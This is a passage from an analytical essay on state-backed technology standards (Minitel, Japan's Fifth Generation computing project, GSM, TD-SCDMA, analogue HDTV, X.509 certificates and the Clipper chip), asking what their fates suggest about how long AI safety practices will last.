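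French law had a broader rule, which outlived Minitel. From September 1986, Minitel services came under the same law as broadcasting. Article 3 of that law, as it appears in *Loi 1986 modifiee 2013* (2015), protects the secrecy of people's choices among electronic communications services unless they agree to disclose them. The wording seems to cover a person's choice of websites, but the rule did not prevent the growth of online tracking. Unlike the Kiosk, the law did not stop companies from collecting the information.

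#### The memory feature

In late 1984 engineers added a feature to the terminal that saved the last page a user had visited, so that she could resume an interrupted session. Newspapers, which saw Minitel as a competitor, warned that Big Brother had arrived. According to IEEE Spectrum, users returned some 3,000 terminals in protest, and the administration soon dropped the feature. The returns were a small share of all terminals, which numbered 120,000 in October 1983 and nearly 1.9 million two years later, so the newspapers' campaign may have influenced the decision more.

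Ten years later the American company Netscape added cookies to its web browser. A cookie is a small file that a site stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise her when she returns. Advertisers soon used cookies to follow people from one site to another. The French public could pressure the single administration that controlled every terminal, but a web user who objected had to deal with a foreign software company and thousands of sites.

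The EU's 2002 directive required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 amendment required sites to get consent first, except for cookies that a service strictly needs. Visitors now have to accept or refuse cookies on each site, whereas French users in 1984 got rid of the feature for everyone.

### Equal treatment and due process

Once the administration had admitted a service, its network treated that service like any other, which Mailland and Driscoll call an early form of net neutrality. Admission itself was not equal, however, because the Kiosk was open only to the press.

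The web was at first more open than Minitel, because anyone could launch a site without state approval. But no rule kept internet providers from slowing or blocking a rival's traffic. In 2015 the EU adopted a regulation that requires providers to treat all traffic equally, with limited exceptions. It doesn't cover search engines or app stores, which now strongly affect whether people find a service. The Digital Markets Act partly fills that gap by forbidding the largest platforms to rank their own services above those of competitors.

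The rules on exclusion arose from complaints about the sex chat lines. In the late 1980s the government drew up a code of conduct, set different prices for different kinds of service and created a consultative committee. Carrel (1990) explains the procedure in *Les sages du Minitel*, an article in France Télécom's magazine. If a service broke its contract, for example by hiding its operator's name or misleading users about its content, France Télécom sent a formal notice demanding a correction. If the provider did nothing, France Télécom had to consult the committee before it could end the contract. The committee had about fifteen members representing the press, service providers and users, and was headed by a member of France's highest administrative court. Its opinion was not binding, and a provider could challenge the outcome in court.

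France Télécom rarely needed the full procedure. The committee's secretary, describing his own institution, said that only 5 per cent of services caused problems and that fewer than one formal notice in ten went unanswered. But France Télécom had a reason to be lenient, since it earned money from every minute callers spent on a chat line. A member of parliament made this objection in January 1993, in a written question about AIDS. The minister replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *SIDA*, that the law gave France Télécom no power over the messages it carried and that it could only end the contract.

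Large web platforms could later exclude people without any of these steps. Thierry gives the example of Facebook, which in February 2011 began removing images of Gustave Courbet's 1866 painting *L'Origine du monde*, a nude that hangs in the Musée d'Orsay. He contrasts this with Minitel, where a provider could appeal to the telecommunications authority and then to the courts.

The French government did not extend its procedure to the web. In 2004 a member of parliament asked why the Minitel committees still existed and suggested giving their work to the telecommunications regulator. The minister replied in February 2006, in the Assemblée nationale's *économie : structures administratives*, that the committees cost about 40,000 euros a year and did useful work, and that the regulator was not responsible for content. The ministry was still considering how to adapt the committees' function to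 the internet.

The EU brought back much of the procedure. A 2019 regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give a business 30 days' notice and reasons before closing its account, with some exceptions. The Digital Services Act, in full force since February 2024, gives users of online platforms a statement of reasons when a company removes their content or suspends them. They can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. But under this law the explanation can arrive with the removal, whereas a Minitel service had a chance to correct the fault first.

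## Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a government bet on one kind of computing, not a standard in the strict sense. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded the inference computers, but nobody had to buy them. Ordinary computers improved faster than these specialized ones, and AI researchers later turned to a different method. Unlike Minitel, which had millions of users who could lose their protections, the Fifth Generation machines had hardly any users outside research.

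### Facts and rules

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. This example, with two facts and a rule, is in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(kenji, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
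```

Suppose a program contains two facts, that Hana is a parent of Kenji and that Kenji is a parent of Yumi. It also contains a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Hana's grandchildren, the computer puts Hana in place of X and searches the facts for a child of hers. It finds Kenji, puts him in place of Y, searches for a child of his, and finds Yumi. The programmer did not have to write instructions for this search.

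The planners thought that logic programs would suit parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at the same time. An ordinary program is hard to divide among processors because each instruction may depend on the results of earlier ones. A logic program leaves the order of work more open. To find the grandchildren of Hana, who has five children, five processors could each search for the children of one of them. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) write in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* that researchers well beyond Japan soon saw the same opportunity.

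Logic programming also had commercial appeal. American AI researchers mostly used another language, LISP, and logic programming was developing mainly outside the United States. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (Hewitt, 2009), MITI hoped this would let Japanese companies leapfrog American ones, after a government project had already helped Japan dominate the market for memory chips.

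### The plan and the machines

In 1979 the non-profit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) set up a committee at MITI's request to decide what kind of computer the country would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) described machines that would converse in everyday language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and write programs from a description of what the user wanted. The planners hoped these machines would raise productivity in farming, fishing and public services, and help Japan care for an ageing population.

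The committee proposed three years of work on basic technologies, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype. The prototype was to have 1,000 processors and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences, or single steps of reasoning, per second.

MITI and the computer manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to run the project. The manufacturers lent it researchers, usually for a few years each, and MITI paid for the research. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) puts the total at about 54 billion yen over eleven years, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to about $417 million. In the tenth year the project employed 90 people at ICOT and 500 at contractors.

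ICOT first built a workstation for Prolog, with an operating system written in an extended version of the language. But Prolog turned out to be awkward for parallel machines because it relies on backtracking, which means that when a program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another option. For example, a program looking for Hana's grandchildren might first try her daughter Aiko, find that Aiko has no children, and go back to try Hana's other child, Kenji. This becomes very complicated when many processors are working at once.

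Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who visited ICOT, designed a parallel version of Prolog without backtracking. In such languages, the computer tests the opening conditions of several rules, commits to the first rule that passes, and drops the rest. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a simpler language on the same principle, which became the core of KL1, the project's main language. KL1 allowed parallel work but gave up the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive. Körner and colleagues write that this arguably reduced the project's influence.

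The finished prototype consisted of five models of parallel machine with about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT reported that a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues put the system's speed at 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the planned range. They also found that the applications were only demonstrations. One, a legal program called Helic-II, used the penal code and past cases to predict possible judgments.

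MITI added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements, and the project ended in March 1993.

### Ordinary computers catch up

In 1981 the project's planners wanted the new computers to run as much existing software as possible. In June 1992 MITI offered the project's own software free to anyone, including foreigners, and in August ICOT put 77 programs on the internet. But many of the largest ran only on ICOT's own machines, which hardly anyone else had.

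A smaller follow-on project, with a budget of 1.3 billion yen a year, tried to solve this problem between April 1993 and March 1995. Its main product, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into the common language C so that they could run on ordinary Unix computers (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*).

Uchida's figures also suggest that ordinary computers had caught up quickly. With KLIC, a single processor in a DEC computer made 3.7 million inferences per second. ICOT's parallel hardware made 150 million, which about 40 of the DEC processors would have matched if the two measurements are comparable and the work had divided perfectly among them.

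Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, pointed to the same weakness in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), writing that one could criticise the institute for naively trying to leapfrog general-purpose microprocessors whose performance grew every year. He also contrasted ICOT's route to large-scale parallel computing with that of ordinary manufacturers, who kept their market by starting with the hardware and languages their customers already used and gradually adding parallel features. ICOT started with a new language and designed machines to suit it. Tick thought the manufacturers' technology was easier to sell, but he did not predict which approach would end up ahead.

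Japan's own manufacturers were not persuaded either. Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs*, says that they refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute the manufacturers' disenchantment to a lack of applications that customers found effective and to ICOT's reliance on a programming language outside the mainstream. A committee appointed by MITI rated the project's results highly as research, but concluded that they were too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialise within a few years.

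Few companies adopted ICOT's technology, even though the software was free. By the end of 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had copied ICOT's files, and dozens of universities were teaching with KLIC. TCP/IP software was also free, and it ran on computers that people already owned.

#### A different approach to AI

The competing approach to AI was neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, argued in June 1992 that the planners had no real alternative to logic at the start, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992), he wrote that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the original plan would make it almost identical to the documents for MITI's next programme,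 Real World Computing.

Today's large language models, which are neural networks, can converse in everyday language, interpret pictures, and write programs from a plain description. These abilities cover much of JIPDEC's 1981 list. The models learnt them mainly from enormous amounts of text and other data, with few hand-written rules. The planners correctly predicted many of the things people would want computers to do, but they were wrong about the method.

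### Was it a failure?

On 5 June 1992, the New York Times described the Fifth Generation project as "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, told the newspaper that critics had once called the project too reckless and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals. The story is reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

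Many of the foreign researchers who evaluated the project that month disagreed. Treleaven called it a major success, arguing that its launch had made Japanese companies take software seriously and that their software industry overtook Europe's during the 1980s. He gave no figures, and it is hard to say how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project "an outstanding success" for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software.

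Tick thought the project's most important result was a generation of computer scientists. ICOT put engineers from rival companies in the same building, gave them email, and encouraged them to publish abroad. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates, and several left their companies for universities at a time when Japanese employees were expected to stay for life. Uchida counts about 30 researchers who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. The New York Times also credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Tick wondered whether Japan needed a national project of this size to create these connections among researchers, and he suggested a permanent research institute instead.

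These evaluators had ties to the project. Tick had received a grant to work at ICOT, Treleaven had worked there briefly, and Bibel had lectured at the conference that launched the project in 1981. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. He wrote that the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask the officials to extend ICOT's life.

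Shapiro, who had helped shape the project, also thought it had met its technical goals. But he had hoped it would prove logic programming superior, and it had only shown that the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on the way ICOT developed its applications. He thought the people who needed the applications should have built them where they would use them. He also warned that the software would "simply die" without ICOT's continuing support.

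In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the project should not be judged by its commercial results. They write that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal of the project". The goal, they say, was to carry out basic research for the benefit of the international community, and they conclude that the project achieved it.

Documents from the time show that competing internationally was one of the project's aims. In 1981 JIPDEC listed meeting international competition among the uses of the new computers, and it expected the project to make the Japanese computer industry more creative and give the country bargaining power. Shapiro's 1983 trip report, *The fifth generation project*, describes ICOT's plan as part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry. Shapiro adds that the plan was also meant to refute the accusation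 that Japan used foreign knowledge without contributing any of its own. This second aim supports Nakamura and Shibuya's view that the planners took basic research seriously from the start.

Nakamura and Shibuya were more cautious in a later paper with Hiroyuki Odagiri, *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997). They found that the project's most important achievement was spreading the knowledge it created, but they doubted that it could be a model for future projects.

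### The programmes it provoked

The project had its largest effect abroad, beginning years before anyone knew whether the machines would work. Treleaven says government delegations left the 1981 conference believing Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might lead the world in computer products.

In the United States, companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Partly in response to Japan, the Defense Department began a long programme on intelligent systems that included tanks able to navigate by themselves. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, the European Commission started a research programme called ESPRIT, and three European manufacturers opened a joint laboratory in Munich.

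These programmes copied Japan's way of organising research more than its technology. Competing companies and universities worked together on problems still far from a product, and governments paid part of the cost. Treleaven recalls that before 1981 European companies and universities had little contact even within one country. By 1992 his university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. The technology did better abroad in one area, running full Prolog in parallel. Körner and colleagues note that other countries did most of this work, and two of the resulting systems, SICStus and Ciao, are still in use.

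Governments began funding joint research because they feared a Japanese lead, and they continued when that lead did not appear. ESPRIT's successors, the European Union's framework programmes, still fund it. This is evidence against the idea that a country's practices are abandoned when its technology fails. But joint research brought companies money, whereas a safety rule usually costs them money, so a safety rule might not have lasted as well.

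### Safety practices tied to one method

The project had few safety norms to lose because its applications never went into general use, but JIPDEC's plan did include some safety requirements. It called for devices to prevent malfunctions, which, together with more intelligent machines, would reduce the danger of a "runaway computer". It also called for protection of secrets and built-in defences against computer crime and unauthorised use.

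JIPDEC also wanted new programming languages that would make programs easier to verify, and machines designed to run those languages. Verifying a program means showing by systematic reasoning that it does what it should. Only people who switched to the new languages would benefit, and most companies did not switch. By contrast, the need to protect secrets is the same on any computer and in any programming language.

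ICOT's monitoring tools had a similar limitation. The institute built monitors specifically for its two largest parallel machines, to show programmers what was happening while a program ran, and they were no use on anyone else's hardware. When ICOT moved KL1 to ordinary computers, its engineers had to write new monitoring and debugging functions. Monitoring continued there because MITI was still funding the work.

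The change from logic to neural networks would have been harder for a safety norm to survive. In a logic program, anyone who doubts that Yumi is Hana's grandchild can read the two facts and the rule and check the conclusion. If a regulator in the 1980s had required AI developers to submit their rules for inspection, the requirement would have been nearly useless for today's models, whose knowledge is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Some current AI safety practices, such as checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, also depend on how today's models work. A change of method could make them useless even if every developer still wanted to follow them.

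## Was state backing the cause?

The usual lesson from OSI, Minitel and the Fifth Generation project is that governments are bad at choosing technologies. Economists have reasons to expect this. Gandal (2002) writes in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* that companies typically know more than regulators about costs and technical progress, and that the prospect of a mandate encourages lobbying. A government that sets a standard early also gives up what it would have learnt by waiting. But a mandate puts everybody on the same technology, whereas competition between standards can leave early buyers with unsupported equipment.

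The three cases cannot show that state backing caused the losses, because TCP/IP also had American government money and a mandate, and it won. Three more state-backed technologies make a fairer test. Europe's GSM mobile standard succeeded, Japan's analogue high-definition television failed, and China's TD-SCDMA did poorly as a mobile standard but contributed to its successor.

### GSM

In the early 1980s most Western European countries had their own mobile telephone network, and subscribers often could not use their phones abroad. In 1982 the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a common system to the association of Europe's postal and telephone administrations. The association set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials, GSM, became the name of the standard.

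The GSM group had many of the weaknesses that people later blamed for OSI's defeat. Its chairman, Thomas Haug, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that the association's 26 countries rarely agreed unanimously, often ignored its voluntary standards and made slow progress. People inside and outside the telephone administrations doubted that the project was realistic. The engineers spent five years on questions such as whether the system should be analogue or digital.

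Governments helped mainly by creating a market. EU heads of state endorsed the project in 1986, according to *Our history* by the mobile operators' association GSMA, and an EU directive then made every member state reserve the same radio frequencies for it. On 7 September 1987, fifteen operators from thirteen countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising to use the common standard and open their networks in 1991. According to the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, the promise of a common standard created a market for which companies could plan their investments, and the deadline gave the work momentum. Dupuis (2007) explains in *From Concept To Reality* that the operators expected mass production to make equipment cheaper and expected phones to work abroad.

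GSM was not free to implement. Temple writes in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy* (2007) that the MoU's signatories tried to give all companies equal patent terms but did not entirely succeed. The large European suppliers licensed their patents to one another.

GSM had more than a million users by the end of 1993. According to Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, every European country had at least one GSM operator by March 1995, when the United States finished its first auction of frequencies for the new digital phone services. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, attributes GSM's success to how public and private organisations coordinated their decisions. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, writes that a single standard gave European manufacturers a market large enough to make them world leaders.

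Others doubt that the mandate deserves so much credit. American operators could choose among four digital standards, and by 2003 three of these had nearly nationwide coverage. Subscribers on different standards could call one another because the networks were connected, so Gandal and colleagues think a single standard matters less for telephones than for many other technologies. In *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, Cabral and Salant (2009) argue that two companies sharing a standard have less reason to pay for research, because each benefits from the other's improvements. Under some conditions in their model, consumers are better off with two standards.

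Europe's next attempt went less smoothly. Europe and Japan wanted one design for third-generation (3G) phones on one global band of frequencies, but *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the plan failed. European governments favoured a standard called WCDMA and required 3G service by the end of 2002, a deadline that no operator in the EU met. By January 2003 the rival CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, while WCDMA had 160,000. Operators with older CDMA networks could upgrade to CDMA2000 fairly easily, but GSM operators needed largely new equipment for WCDMA. WCDMA had been in service for only a little over a year, and it later recovered. Still, European governments used much the same method both times, and it led to a quick success the first time and a slow start the second.

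### TD-SCDMA

China's government wanted a 3G standard of its own, partly to save the licence fees that operators paid to foreign patent holders, according to The Next Web's *China Mobile reportedly ditches sub-standard homegrown 3G network* (2011). The Chinese company Datang developed the standard, TD-SCDMA, with Siemens of Germany. When the government issued 3G licences in 2009, it assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and allowed two smaller state-owned operators to use WCDMA and CDMA2000.

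China Mobile had wanted WCDMA, which would have made it easier for customers to use their phones abroad. An analyst told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that Beijing thought China Mobile had the best chance of making the Chinese standard succeed. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the company's total investment at about 200 billion yuan, including the cost of promoting phones that worked on the network.

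China had three 3G standards, so their results can be compared. In July 2011 China Mobile had about two-thirds of all Chinese mobile subscribers. In November, according to the press report *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*, it had only 40 per cent of the 118 million 3G subscribers, or about 47 million, and many of those used fixed-line handsets and no mobile data. The operators also differed in their prices and phones, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that China Mobile lost customers because of the national standard.

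The investment in TD-SCDMA was also useful for fourth-generation (4G) networks. TD-SCDMA sends and receives on the same frequency by taking turns, which suits internet use because people download much more than they upload. The 4G standard TD-LTE uses the same approach, and China Economic Review described TD-SCDMA as laying the groundwork for it. TD-LTE is one of the two variants of LTE, which operators use worldwide, so this time Chinese engineers contributed to a shared standard instead of competing with one. China Mobile was far keener on TD-LTE than on TD-SCDMA, and Weinland reported that the company expected to have 200,000 4G towers by the end of 2013.

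### Japan's analogue high-definition television

In 1968 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began work on a television system with 1,125 lines in each picture instead of the usual 525. Its engineers compressed the signal digitally to fit it into one satellite channel, then broadcast it in analogue form. The compression reduced the signal's bandwidth from 20 to 8.1 megahertz, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *LSIs for analog high-definition television (MUSE system)*. Between 1970 and 1994 Japan spent well over $1 billion on the technology, compared with about $200 million in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan stumbles in high-tech TV race* (1994).

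Ordinary television sets could not show Japan's high-definition broadcasts without a converter, and Sony's first high-definition set cost about $33,000 in December 1990. Two ministries subsidised purchases by towns and museums, but the sums were small. In late 1990, American regulators decided to favour a fully digital system, which made Japan's partly analogue one look obsolete before most people had seen it.

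*Digital Television in Europe and Japan* (Hart, 1999) describes how hard it was for Japan to move away from its analogue system. In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the ministry official in charge of broadcasting, proposed an early move to digital. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Japan would abandon its system, but NHK and the manufacturers protested, and Egawa withdrew the proposal. NHK had invested in satellites and studios, and the manufacturers in picture tubes and chips. NHK stopped resisting an early change only after new managers took over in 1997, and it continued analogue broadcasts until 2007.

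By June 1997 Japanese consumers had bought about 398,000 full high-definition receivers, 572,000 converters that showed high-definition broadcasts as ordinary pictures, and 8.3 million widescreen sets without high definition. Hart concludes that viewers preferred wider screens and more programmes to sharper pictures.

### The six cases compared

| Case | State money | Free to implement? | Connection with rivals | Size of market | Outcome |
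|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | Public funding and purchasing rules in several countries | No, buyers paid for documents and software | Needed a bridge to TCP/IP | Potentially worldwide, but few working networks | Lost to TCP/IP, though parts survive |
| Minitel | Free terminals, paid for by a state telephone monopoly | Free guidelines for services, but entry needed approval | Limited gateway from 1988 | 6.5 million terminals, nearly all in France | Lost to the web |
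| Fifth Generation | About 54 billion yen | Yes, from 1992 | Little until KLIC ran its programs on ordinary computers | Research laboratories | Few users, but many trained researchers |
| GSM | Mainly indirect, through reserved frequencies and state telephone administrations | No, companies held patents | Calls to all telephone networks | Operators in 13 countries committed in 1987 | Won in Europe and spread abroad |
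| TD-SCDMA | About 200 billion yuan from a state-owned operator | No, but meant to reduce foreign licence fees | Calls to all networks, but needed its own phones | China only, about 47 million subscribers in 2011 | Weak in 3G, useful in 4G |
| Japanese analogue television | Part of a national total of over $1 billion, plus small subsidies | In practice no, as decoder chips alone cost over $900 a set in 1993 | Converters for ordinary sets | Japan only, under a million receivers and converters by 1997 | Lost to digital |

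### The failures people remember

Only one of the six cases is a clear success, but the cases are not a random sample, so this does not show that state-backed standards usually fail. OSI, Minitel and the Fifth Generation project appear in discussions of AI because they are famous failures.

Suppose governments had backed forty standards and half had succeeded. If writers remembered ten of the failures and two of the successes, the success rate would look like one in six. Nobody has a complete list of state-backed standards from which to calculate the real rate.

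Successful standards are easy to forget because users seldom have a reason to think about them. Few people outside broadcasting have heard of the Digital Video Broadcasting group, which 120 broadcasters, manufacturers, satellite operators and public agencies formed in September 1993, soon after Europe dropped its own partly analogue high-definition system. The group's specifications became the basis of digital television in much of Europe. Hart quotes an observer who attributed this to the group's decision to work out what broadcasters needed before choosing the technology.

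Private failures are also easy to forget, and people who remember only state failures have nothing to compare them with. In the early 1970s, two camps of record companies sold incompatible systems for quadraphonic sound, which used four speakers. The companies owned plenty of popular recordings, but customers worried about buying the wrong system, and both systems had failed by the middle of the decade. Gandal uses this as an example of what can go wrong when the market chooses a standard.

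Hindsight also affects explanations. If GSM had failed, historians could have blamed its 26 quarrelling countries, voluntary standards and slow committees, as they blamed OSI's committees. Early verdicts can also be too favorable. Marukawa notes that the Chinese media celebrated TD-SCDMA as a successful case of "indigenous innovation".

### A model of adoption

Economists describe a user's choice between systems with a simple sum:

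value = quality + network benefit − price

Quality here means what the system would be worth to someone if nobody else used it, and the network benefit is the value other users add. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers rely on the number of users they expect, because they have to choose before anyone knows the final number.

In an invented example, a system's value is its quality plus 0.1 for every million users. A national system has quality 10 and 25 million users. An open system has quality 6 and costs the same.

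- The national system is worth 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 to each user. The open system is worth 6 plus 0.1 for every million users, so it becomes the better choice above 65 million users.
- A government subsidy worth 2 to each user raises the national system's value to 14.5. The open system now needs more than 85 million users. If it gains 10 million a year, the subsidy has bought the national system two years.
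- If 5 million people leave the national system, its network benefit falls and the open system needs only 60 million users without the subsidy. Each departure makes the next one more likely.

A gateway that lets users of the two systems reach one another removes the open system's advantage, because both systems then have the same network benefit. The national system stays 4 ahead however many users the open one has, and the open system can win only by becoming better or cheaper. If the gateway passes on only half the benefit of the other system's users, the open system can still win, but it needs more than 105 million users instead of 65 million. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while companies with small networks tend to favour it.

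Expectations can also decide which system wins. Suppose 100 million people have to choose at the same time and neither system has any users yet. If everyone expects the rest to choose the national system, the national system is worth 20 to each person and the open system is worth 6. If everyone expects the rest to choose the open system, the open system is worth 16 and the national system is worth 10. In both cases people choose the system they expect others to choose, although everyone would be better off with the national system. The Copenhagen memorandum probably helped GSM by giving manufacturers and operators good reason to expect a large network before one existed.

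Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied how one technology gets ahead of another. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each kind prefers a different technology. Both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. At first all buyers choose their favourite, but if chance brings enough of one kind early on, their technology gets so far ahead that the other kind chooses it too. In the example above, a buyer who prefers the national system by 4 would choose the open system once it was 40 million users ahead. Arthur warns against concluding that the winner must have been better.

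He also explains why subsidies can disappoint. Once the open system has 100 million users, it is worth 16, against 12.5 for the national system. A subsidy worth 3 would win nobody back because it is smaller than the gap of 3.5, while one worth 4 would win back everyone. A government can therefore spend heavily for years and see hardly any result if its subsidy is smaller than the gap.

In this model, state backing can cause a standard's defeat only indirectly, for example if it delays the product, worsens its quality or confines it to one country. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) found that if only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, an owner willing to invest in promoting it, that technology may win even when it is inferior. A government that subsidises a standard is in a similar position to a sponsor.

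The model leaves out a lot. The example adds the same benefit for every new user, but Katz and Shapiro assume that each adds less than the one before. If the benefit levels off early enough, the open system never makes up for its lower quality. A laboratory test of the 1986 model, *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003), had mixed results, although buyers chose much as the theory predicts. Gandal also cites the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argued that policy debates were premature until researchers could measure how much network effects matter in real markets. Nobody has measured them for OSI or Minitel well enough to replace the example's invented numbers.

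### What separated GSM from the others

All six projects had state backing of some kind, so state backing cannot explain why GSM won and others lost. Free implementation does not explain the difference either, since ICOT gave its software away and gained few users, while GSM succeeded even though companies had to deal with patents.

The size of the market fits the results better than state backing does. Of the six cases, only GSM had promises from operators in many countries to build networks by a fixed date. More governments backed OSI, but the American rule covered only government purchases. Minitel, TD-SCDMA and Japanese high-definition television each depended on one country. GSM's first users could also call anyone with a telephone, so they did not have to wait for others to join. TD-SCDMA had the same advantage, which may be why it kept tens of millions of subscribers despite its faults.

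A competing explanation is that several of the losers committed to a technique that other techniques were about to overtake. Minitel used 1970s videotex, the Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, and NHK chose analogue transmission a few years before digital television became practical. GSM's engineers kept the choice between analogue and digital open for years before choosing digital. The timing of a government's commitment may do more harm than the commitment itself, and a private company can also commit too early.

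The evidence for either explanation is weak. With only one clear winner among the six cases, almost any feature unique to GSM could explain its success. Market size is partly a result of success, so the promises made in 1987 are better evidence than the number of users in 1993. The cases are also not independent, since three of the six come from telecommunications and two from Japan. There is stronger evidence that state backing alone doesn't cause failure, because GSM and TCP/IP both had it and succeeded.

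Having started in private companies therefore does not protect American AI safety practices. Price may matter more to their future than who backs them. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) argues that Chinese equipment for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks won much of Asia, Africa and Latin America because it was "good enough, cheap enough", and that Chinese open-weight models could do the same. American security warnings won sympathy, but poorer countries did not want to pay more for other suppliers' equipment, and bans on Chinese equipment came after many had installed it.

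The 5G contest resembles the example with a working gateway because Chinese and Western suppliers built to the same international standard. A phone on one company's network could reach phones on all the others, so buyers could compare suppliers on quality and price alone. If AI models are as easy to substitute for one another, a safety practice that makes a model more expensive or less useful will make it less attractive to any buyer who does not value the protection.

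## What happened to security rules made by one country

Several security rules have nevertheless spread well beyond the country that made them and lasted for decades. Between the 1980s and 2000, governments, especially the US government, set many of the rules for protecting computers and communications. Some of these protections are now in every web browser, while others survived only as weaknesses that attackers could use.

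Most of the cases concern encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10 billion trillion years.

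### X.509 certificates

Whoever runs a café's wireless network could try to impersonate a customer's bank when she opens its website. Her browser detects the fraud using a certificate, a small file that links the website's name to a public key. Each public key is paired with a private key. The owner of the private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. X.509 is the standard format for certificates.

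1. The bank's server sends its certificate. It contains the site's name, its public key, the dates between which it is valid, and the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a site.
2. The browser confirms that the name matches the address the customer asked for and that the certificate has not expired.
3. It checks the authority's signature. That authority usually has a certificate signed by another authority, so the browser follows the signatures until it reaches a root, an authority whose public key came with the browser or the operating system.
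4. The server signs some fresh random numbers with its private key, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate. An impostor can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but cannot produce this signature.
5. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning. Otherwise the two sides agree on a key for the session and start to encrypt.

X.509 was an international standard, not one country's rule. The CCITT, the telecommunications body that had turned down the datagram, published it in 1988 as part of X.500, the OSI standard for a worldwide directory of people and organisations. Its certificates were meant to help control who could use and change the directory. Nobody built the directory, but in the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape used X.509 in its system for encrypting web traffic, so that shoppers could recognise a genuine shop. An IETF group then adapted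 the format to the internet and published its rules in 1999.

The web kept the certificate format, which an international committee wrote, but changed who decides which authorities to trust. OSI's designers had expected authorities to be arranged by country and organisation, like the directory. On the web, a few companies that make browsers and operating systems, most of them American, choose the root authorities and enforce the standard. In 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates for Google and other sites from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

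### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze, who worked in the company's research laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government feared that criminals would use the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T recalled its original model and in April 1993 announced one that contained the chip.

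Clipper used a secret encryption method called Skipjack. Its 80-bit key made it much stronger than the usual 56-bit standard, but the government kept a way to decrypt the communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the procedure for doing so.

1. The factory gave every chip a permanent key. The government split a copy into two parts and deposited them with agencies in the Commerce and Treasury departments.
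2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key for that call alone.
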